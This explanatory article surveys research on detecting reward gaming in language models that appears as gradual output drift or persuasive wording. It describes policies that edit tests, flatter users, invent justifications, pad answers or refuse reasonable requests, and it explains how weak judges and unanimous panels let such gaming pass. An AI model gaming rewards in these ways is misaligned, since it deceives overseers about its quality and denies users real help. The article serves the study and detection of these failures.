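# Detecting Reward Gaming That Appears as Gradual Drift or Persuasive Wording in Language Models

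## What gradual and persuasive reward gaming is

Reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when the score used to train or evaluate an AI model rises without a matching rise in what developers wanted it to measure. In language models, it is sometimes crude, as when a model asked to fix a program edits the program's tests instead. It can also be gradual, with the model's writing slowly changing, or persuasive, with answers phrased in ways that make them look better than they are. These last two forms are harder to catch because each answer may look acceptable on its own and the score rises just as it would if the model had improved.

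### How a score shapes a language model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure, developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and change the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model being trained this way is called the policy. Developers repeat this cycle hundreds or thousands of times and save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, along the way.

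The ratings have to come from somewhere, and people cannot read every response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then gives every new answer a number. The usual training objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

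where KL, short for KL divergence, is a number for how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the policy.

Instead of training a reward model, developers can ask a language model, called a judge, to grade answers. They often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖ · sₖ, where sₖ is the judge's score on criterion k and wₖ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for clear advice and 2 for attention to safety. An answer with the wrong diagnosis but clear, safe advice earns 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 out of 10. For code and mathematics, a program can supply the reward instead, for instance by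 running tests.

Whatever its source, the number that training actually optimizes is the proxy reward.

### Why every score is a proxy

Developers want correct and useful answers but have no easy way to measure whether they are getting them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the substitutes they use. Establishing true correctness takes experts with unlimited time, so developers rely on ratings from people in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Developers then replace these raters with a reward model that imitates them and inherits their weaknesses.

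This also applies to judges and tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a judge stands in for human opinion and has blind spots of its own. Tests are objective but narrow, since they check only the result and not how the model reached it.

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In model training, the reward model is the measure. It is accurate on the kind of text it was fitted to, but training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text that the reward model overrates.

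*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small error in the reward can be enough to cause reward gaming. The researchers trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, using a classifier's estimate that the grid was valid as the reward. Among the million examples used to fit the classifier, they planted 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, which were the only examples ending in the digit 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers sampled. After reinforcement learning, the reward was above 0.8 out of 1 and about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a model trained only to imitate the examples, errors included.

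The Sudoku result depends on mistaken labels, but reward gaming can also arise when labels are correct. In a Chinese-to-English translation experiment by Pang and colleagues, expert annotators had reasonably marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. The learned reward therefore favoured ellipses, and the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters during training. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In other runs, the model overused the word "conduct", often in sentences where it made no sense.

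Gaps in the rating data can also lead to reward gaming. When the same team rewarded a summarizer for faithfulness to its source articles, more than 90% of its summaries shrank to two tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer. The shortest summary in the rating data had seven tokens, so the data included no low ratings for near-empty text. These were small, specialized models, and the Sudoku flaws were deliberate. The paper establishes that reward gaming happens in text generation, but not how often.

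### Obvious exploits, drift and persuasive wording

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list. Its program opens the test file and replaces every check with a line that always passes, so the tests pass even though the function does not sort. Anyone who reads the code can see what happened, and a rule against editing test files would block it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the familiar variants: deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

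Drift is a change in the distribution of a policy's outputs on the same prompts between checkpoints or releases. For example, a customer-service model might end 5% of its answers with a bulleted list of "key takeaways" early in training and 70% six hundred steps later. The lists are accurate, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that include them, so the model's score rises even though customers get their problems solved no more often than before.

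Persuasive wording is phrasing that raises an evaluator's rating of an answer without making it more correct or useful. For example, a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1933. An early checkpoint answers that it was probably 1931. A later checkpoint answers that it was 1931 and that the city's engineering records confirm this, although the model has seen no such records. Both answers give the same wrong year, but a hurried reader is more likely to accept the second.

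The two forms overlap. A policy that drifts towards confident phrasing shows both, and many of the patterns in the survey by Wang and colleagues could count as either.

| Pattern | How it appears in the text | Why it earns a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding, restatement, extra reasoning steps | Raters find complex answers hard to assess and take length for thoroughness |
| Format | Headings, lists, elaborate layout | Layout went along with approval in the preference data |
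| Flattery | Agreement with the user, including on errors | Raters tend to prefer answers that affirm their views |
| Confident tone | An authoritative manner, whatever the evidence | Tone is an easy cue for a reward model to pick up |
| Invented justification | A plausible argument or explanation that did not produce the answer | The evaluator sees the argument on the page and cannot check where it came from |

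Some forms of reward gaming are specific to rubrics. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by claiming to have ensured safety, without meeting the criterion. Under the medical rubric above, one such sentence could earn 2 points. Shan and Shao also describe policies that satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety.

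Reward gaming involves more than length, so counting tokens is not enough to detect it. *HARVE* (2026), a study of the internal features that reward models associate with gamed answers, found a broad cluster of stylistic traits whose strength correlated only weakly (0.20) with differences in token count.

### Splitting the score into parts

A simple equation makes the problem precise:

score = true quality + bias + noise

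True quality is what the developers care about. Bias is whatever the evaluator systematically adds or subtracts for other features of the answer, such as its length or tone. Noise is the random amount by which a judge's marks would vary if it graded the same answer twice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the score into these three parts for experiments with deliberately planted biases. It defines gaming as the case where average bias rises over training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

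Suppose a policy's average score on a ten-point scale climbs from 6.5 to 7.5, and the starting score is made up of 6.0 points of true quality and 0.5 of bias. The later score might be 7.0 points of quality and the same 0.5 of bias, which would mean the model has improved. It might equally be 5.8 points of quality and 1.7 of bias, which would mean the model has got slightly worse while its answers have become more persuasively worded. A chart of the score looks the same in both cases.

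Collecting more scores does not remove the bias. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer, averaging over 1,000 independently graded answers reduces it to about 0.03 points. The bias does not shrink because it points the same way every time, so the average is a very precise measurement of quality plus bias.

In a mixed case, quality might reach 6.4 while bias reaches 1.1, so the policy improves by 0.4 but its score rises by 1.0. The strict definition would not count this as gaming, because quality rose. More than half of the gain is still spurious, though, which matters to anyone deciding whether a new model is as good as its score. A definition that requires a *matching* rise in quality would count this case as gaming.

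The equation is more a way of accounting for errors than a theory of them. It puts every systematic error into one term, whose many components can change separately. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives a small example of the trouble this causes. A policy trained against a small judge model began to produce implausibly long and over-polite replies. After the researchers added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared.

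Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of displacement in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but did not change on a multiple-choice test. With the penalty set to zero, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, which suggests that the penalty caused these changes.

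They also prove a more general result. Suppose developers remove one bias from a reward and then evaluate the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers. They cannot tell from any score computed on that set whether the correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or did harm, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. This is because the trained policy writes different answers, and the damage occurs in those answers.

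### Why ordinary checks miss it

The obvious safeguard is to read a sample of outputs, which works well for the sorting program but much less well against drift. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one very small model came to start nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", followed by a stock phrase and then "However". Many of these answers were truthful, and any one of them would have looked to a reviewer like an ordinary, slightly stiff reply. The odd thing was how many answers followed the pattern, which a reviewer could see only by comparing early checkpoints with late ones.

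Comparing each checkpoint with the one just before it may not be enough either. In the customer-service example, the share of answers with a closing list rose by 65 percentage points over 600 steps, or about 1 point every ten steps at a steady pace. A reviewer who samples 200 answers per checkpoint has a sampling error of around 3 points, and so can find no clear change between any two neighbouring checkpoints even though the policy has changed a lot overall.

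The evaluators used to check a model often share the weakness that training exploited. If people are swayed by rhetoric, a reward model trained on their ratings will score rhetoric highly, the policy will learn to produce it, and the people who check the result will be swayed again. Wen and colleagues found this pattern on question-answering and programming tasks. After RLHF, human approval rose by between 6.0% and 14.3%, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. Using a different evaluator can help somewhat. In the dialogue study, the exploits were less effective against a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

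OpenAI had several of these problems at once in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it, though users' approval is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive evaluation and user test results. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

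### Whether the model has to intend it

Nothing described so far requires a model that schemes, although words such as "gaming" and "persuasive" suggest one. The training step raises the probability of whatever scored well, regardless of why it scored well. As *Coding or Cheating?* observes, it therefore reinforces behaviour that merely satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. The Sudoku model, for example, was a tiny network that could only continue a string of digits, yet it exploited its classifier thoroughly.

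Developers don't have to intend the result either. Wen and colleagues chose ordinary training methods to test whether misleading answers would arise without anyone asking for them, and found that they did.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that more capable policies can come to represent the evaluator as separate from the task and manipulate it strategically. They may be right, and this would matter a great deal for how such a model behaves elsewhere. But a claim about what happens inside the model needs its own evidence, because a rising score and a changed writing style can occur whether or not the policy represents its evaluator.

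## Choosing a reference to check the reward against

A second score with different weaknesses can sometimes separate quality from bias, which averaging more scores cannot do. Developers have each checkpoint answer prompts held out from training, then grade the answers with both the proxy reward and a reference reward. The reference reward is a better but still imperfect score that plays no part in training. While the policy is improving, both scores normally rise. If the proxy reward keeps rising after the reference reward has levelled off or begun to fall, the later gains are suspect.

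Suppose the proxy reward at steps 0, 200, 400 and 600 is 50, 60, 70 and 78, and the reference reward is 40, 48, 49 and 45. The two rewards diverge after step 200. Between steps 200 and 400, the proxy reward rises by ten points and the reference reward by one. The reference reward peaks around step 400. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward gets the one from step 600, which has a lower reference reward than the one from step 200.

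### The fitted curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people, because human labels are expensive and fitting a curve takes many of them. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model had produced the labels, its score was the true target in this artificial setting, a reference that no real project has.

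The researchers optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when d is 5. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully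 predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

A shortfall and a downturn have different likely causes. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the error has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra proxy point brings only 0.75 of a gold point on average, so the gap between the curves widens but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to the policy moving beyond the kind of text the proxy was fitted to. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, which fits that explanation.

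The 2022 results give little support for limiting the KL divergence instead of checking the reward against a reference. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so a safe limit for one method can't be used to infer a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

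*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the reference, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the downturn.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarified how much data the proxy needs. It repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best gold score a proxy can deliver grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the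 KL allowance should grow in line with log M, because beyond that, optimization exploits the proxy's errors. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the rule is still untested in ordinary reinforcement learning.

As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, all of these designs can measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The designs may also transfer poorly to real settings because reward models tend to resemble one another. Anyone who uses a stronger model as a reference today faces both problems.

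### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026 a team at the data and evaluation company Scale AI applied the test to rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They trained two on medical prompts and two on science prompts, using a weak judge for one of each pair and a strong judge for the other. Only the prompts and the judge differed between runs. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with open weights.

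The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were frontier models when the study began. The panel and the training judge were given the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions, so any difference in score came from the judges. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both the medical and science domains. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and most of its errors favoured the policy.

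To separate new learning from what the model could already do, the researchers looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted at the checkpoint before, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel ÷ weight of all new credits

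Suppose the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 130 of them. The exploitation rate is 130/200, or 65%. A criterion that only two of the three panel judges reject does not count as exploited, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

| Run | Training judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
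| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the proxy reward rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help, as the medical exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong judge, the proxy reward and the panel's score stayed close, but the panel still rejected about a fifth of the new credits.

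The starting rate of 39% may partly reflect an inconsistent judge rather than heavy gaming in the first 25 steps. A judge that wavers on borderline criteria will accept some that it rejected at the previous checkpoint, and these count as new credits even if the answers have hardly changed. The rise in the rate is more informative than its starting level, but the rate can also rise because there are fewer correct new credits. If 78 of 200 new credits are wrong early on, the rate is 39%. If the policy later makes fewer real improvements and 78 of 120 are wrong, the rate is 65%, although the number of wrong credits is the same. A developer should therefore plot the counts alongside the rate.

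Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained under the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its checkpoint scores give 19%). Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level. These results are useful support because the prompts and rubrics were new, although another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The team trained each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much these curves would vary between runs.

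### How the judges went wrong

Across the four runs, the training judge wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three types of failure were about equally common.

In 36.0% of cases the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as listing two symptoms when the rubric asked for three. In another 34.6% the judge credited the answer with something it didn't state. For example, an answer that calls a symptom serious might earn credit for advising the patient to see a doctor, even though it never gives that advice. In the remaining 29.4% the judge matched too loosely. For example, it sometimes accepted a general remark about blood changes in pregnancy when the criterion required the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass.

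All three errors favour answers that touch on many topics without committing to much. A policy can exploit them gradually by becoming a little broader and vaguer at each step. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. This suggests a common difficulty in checking rubrics rather than a quirk of one model. The evidence for this is weaker than the counts because one of the panel's own members wrote the descriptions.

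### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A stronger judge can only apply the rubric more accurately. To test whether the rubric itself was a good target, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained under the strong judge with the base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

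The rubric-free judges also scored separate qualities from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02. During training, its answers grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters.

The make-up of the rubrics is a plausible reason. They gave 90.2% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria for including something to 42.5%, while its rate on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so they have shown only an association. HealthBench fits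 the explanation, since 22.5% of its weight was on things to avoid and the overall mark fell much less, by 0.24 points.

The rubric-free judges were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter accurate one. Different instructions would probably have weakened their preference for the base model. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, and the researchers separately found that longer answers contained more incorrect claims.

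A developer who uses rubrics therefore needs two comparisons. Regrading the answers with the same rubric but a better judge reveals the training judge's errors, and regrading them without the rubric reveals what the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, only the first comparison looked reassuring.

### A signal that needs no outside judge

Running a frontier panel at every checkpoint costs money, and some developers cannot do it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble its answers when given the rubric.

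At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric into the policy's instructions and samples ten answers per prompt. The same policy then computes how probable each of those answers is with the rubric in view and with only the user's prompt. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

Suppose the average is −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it, a gap of −0.30. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −0.95, the gap shrinks to −0.15, so the policy has become more likely to write rubric-following answers unprompted. When the gap stops shrinking or starts to widen, the policy has stopped moving in that direction, regardless of the training judge's score.

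In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked in mid-training under the weak judges but kept closing under the strong ones. The checkpoint with the best gap was always within 100 steps of the one the panel scored highest. The proxy reward, by contrast, was at or near its highest at the end of every run. The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse, so the researchers had the panel grade those answers from both weak-judge runs. The answers stayed good throughout.

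The benefit was modest in these runs. On medical prompts with the weak judge, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score across the three model sizes, while stopping where the proxy peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The method requires access to the policy's token probabilities. Because it takes the rubric as the standard of good writing, it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing while rubric-free judges came to prefer the base model.

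### Fixed bias and shifting bias

A reference judge has biases too, so a gap between two judges does not prove gaming. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a *change* in the gap is better evidence. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they graded the models' answers to separate benchmark prompts with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call the gold judge.

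They tracked the proxy–gold gap, which is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's score, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. When all criteria count equally, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the underclaim fraction, the share that only the gold judge accepts. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model at step 600, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge 48.7%. The gap of 39.0 points is the 41.5% overclaimed minus the 2.5% underclaimed, so almost all the disagreements were overclaims.

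On the benchmark's own medical scoring, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the gold score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

A fixed bias in the judges cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. If the training judge always adds 20 points to true quality and the gold judge always adds 5, the gap is 15 points at every checkpoint, and both scores move with true quality. The two scores also move together under a more realistic fixed error, in which each judge wrongly accepts a constant share e of unmet criteria. If an answer meets a share q of the criteria, a judge's score is q + e(1 − q). The size of the gap now depends on q, but for any e below 1 the score still moves in the same direction as q. Curves that move in opposite directions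 are therefore stronger evidence of reward gaming than a gap that only changes size.

A judge's bias can change as the policy's style changes. Suppose true quality stays at 60 throughout training, and the gold judge marks down long answers with many headings. As the policy drifts towards such answers, the gold judge's bias goes from 0 to −10 while the training judge's goes from +5 to +15. The gold score therefore falls from 60 to 50, and the proxy score rises from 65 to 75. A developer who saw these scores could wrongly conclude that the answers had got worse, when only their style had changed. The policy is still gaming the training judge, because the proxy score rose ten points with no gain in quality. Developers can test directly whether a gold judge is sensitive to style in this way.

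The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose quality falls from 60 to 55 while both judges develop a bias of +10 towards the new style. Both curves rise by five points and the gap stays at zero, so the test misses real gaming.

Yang and colleagues concede that their comparison cannot rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy. But their other evidence makes a real decline likely. Late answers from the ordinary training runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science prompt hit the length limit. Part of the decline on science prompts may therefore come from truncated answers, which are a less subtle failure than persuasive padding.

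### How well Rubric Dropout worked

The remedy in the paper's title removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric so that their scores stay comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organized" earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is absent. Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single fixed version of the criteria, and the remedy follows the same logic by varying the criteria during training.

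The figures below are average gold scores, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and domain | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the largest science model, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The overclaim fraction fell from 37.3% to 29.5%, so the training judge was still crediting much that the gold judge rejected. The best checkpoints were usually about as good with dropout as without, so a developer with a reliable reference could get much of the benefit by stopping early. Dropping too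 much of the rubric did harm. At 60%, the 8-billion-parameter medical model did slightly worse than with the full rubric.

Several of the smaller improvements may be chance. The team trained every configuration once except the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the rubric dropped, which they trained twice. Its average gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so only one of the two runs showed a gain. Given the three-point difference between those runs, the seven-point gain for the largest science model seems reliable, but the medical gains do not. A variant that drops near-duplicate criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, which is also within that difference.

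### Choosing judges, prompts and a panel rule

The reference judge should come from a different developer than the training judge, because models from the same developer are more likely to share tendencies. Claims that the judges come from different families are worth checking. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, one of the three panel members came from OpenAI, as did both training judges. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so a weakness common to OpenAI's models would cause it to miss some of the gaming. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using a training judge from OpenAI and a reference judge from Anthropic, but with only one reference judge, their result could reflect that judge's peculiarities.

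A panel's voting rule matters as much as its membership. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion guards against false alarms. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and their errors are independent, all three will reject only about one in 8,000 such criteria. But the same rule is poor at catching persuasive wording. If each judge independently and wrongly accepts 20% of unmet criteria, all three will reject only 0.8³, or about 51%, of them, so nearly half of the gaming goes uncounted. A majority vote would catch about 90%. It makes sense to record every judge's verdict and compute both figures, using the unanimous count as a cautious minimum and the majority count as a best estimate.

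The proxy and reference judges should grade the same answers. Comparing the proxy reward on training prompts with a reference score on new prompts does not separate reward gaming from ordinary failure to generalize. The prompts should also be absent from training, which takes some checking. Yang and colleagues used a science training set built from the same collection as their science benchmark, and they found that only 368 of the benchmark's 703 prompts were new. They reported results on those 368. The full set showed the same trends, slightly weaker.

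The reference must stay the same for every checkpoint. Some training methods rewrite the rubric as the policy changes, and Shan and Shao warn that this can produce feedback loops and let the criteria drift. If developers change the reference rubric or switch to a new judge midway, they need to regrade the earlier checkpoints. Otherwise the new rubric or judge could itself cause a shift in the curve.

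Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because a reference grades far fewer answers than the training judge. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, their gold judge costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as the training judge, which makes it too expensive to grade every training answer. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 prompts, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data, or about a million gradings. Having three judges grade 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints would add 17,100. Even at 20 times the price per grading, that would increase the judging bill by roughly a third, and checking every 50 steps would halve that increase.

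No choice of judges helps when all of them share the same blind spot. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out, and their figures give some reason for concern. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. On a different set of answers, the panel members scored only about 80 out of 100 against the verdicts of medical and science experts, using a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. Experts disagree with one another to a similar extent, so not all of the difference is error by the models. Still, near-unanimity among the judges does not show that they are right. The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, which suggests that the panel's main advantage was that the policy had not trained against the panel.

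Developers can avoid this problem by using a reference whose errors have a different source. For code this can be a fresh set of tests, and for factual questions a list of known answers, since tone affects neither. For open-ended writing it usually means experts with enough time to look things up, who need to grade only a sample. For example, a developer could give them 200 criteria that every judge accepted at an early checkpoint and 200 from a late one. If the experts find 10 unmet criteria in the first batch and 30 in the second, the judges' shared error has grown from 5% to 15% of accepted criteria. The margin of error on that 10-point increase is about 6 points either way. The developer then has to discount any rise in the reference reward accordingly, even if the two reward curves never diverged.

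## Tracking how outputs drift during training and between releases

A reference reward can show that answers are getting worse while the training score rises, but not what changed in the writing. It also misses any change that all the judges reward. Counting text features avoids the judges' shared biases because the counts don't depend on who grades the answer. The developer has each checkpoint answer the same prompts, counts features such as length or words of praise, and compares the counts with those from an early checkpoint. The comparison shows how the policy's writing changed and when, but not whether the change was harmful.

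### Prompts, settings and stored answers

The prompts have to stay the same throughout. If users start asking more questions about fantasy games, mentions of dragons will rise even if the model hasn't changed. Like a reference reward, the prompts should be kept out of training. They should also cover every setting in which people use the model, including its various system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

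Sampling in proportion to real traffic can hide a change that occurs mostly in a small share of that traffic. Suppose a word appears in 0.275% of all responses, and two thirds of those responses come from a persona that accounts for 2.5% of traffic. About 7% of the persona's responses then contain the word, so a sample of 200 of them would include about 15 with the word. A proportional sample of 200 would include only about five responses from the persona and would probably miss the word.

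Sampling settings matter as much as prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice, varying the proportion that was harmful. Kaplan measured how often each copy declined resources or power beyond what its task needed. With reasoning on, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. This drift came from bad training data rather than a reward, but a developer who samples in only one mode could miss drift from either cause.

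Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is safer to rerun the baseline model alongside each new checkpoint. Sampling one checkpoint twice also helps, because comparing the two samples shows how much the counts vary when nothing has changed. Across 40 model configurations, Kaplan's two samples typically differed by about 3 points.

Outsiders who track released models also can't assume that a name always refers to the same model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of eight developers' models, reports that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its service names with a version less prone to repetition. Every stored response therefore needs a date. Storing the responses as well as the counts lets developers later count features that nobody thought of at the time.

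### Counting known features

Developers can begin with features that evaluators are known to favour.

| Feature | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per answer | The average can stay the same while answers split into very short and very long ones |
| Lists and headings | Share of answers with at least one | Some prompts ask for a list |
| Hedges | "Perhaps", "it seems", "I'm not sure" | A justified hedge counts the same as an empty one |
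| Praise | Share of answers that compliment the user or the question | The policy may switch to compliments that are not on the list |
| Certainty words | "Clearly", "definitely", "confirms" | "Not clearly" counts as certainty |

Recording word counts both per answer and per 1,000 words makes it possible to tell longer answers from a change in style. If answers grow from 200 to 400 words but the policy's vocabulary hasn't changed, most words will appear about twice as often per answer, while their counts per 1,000 words will stay about the same.

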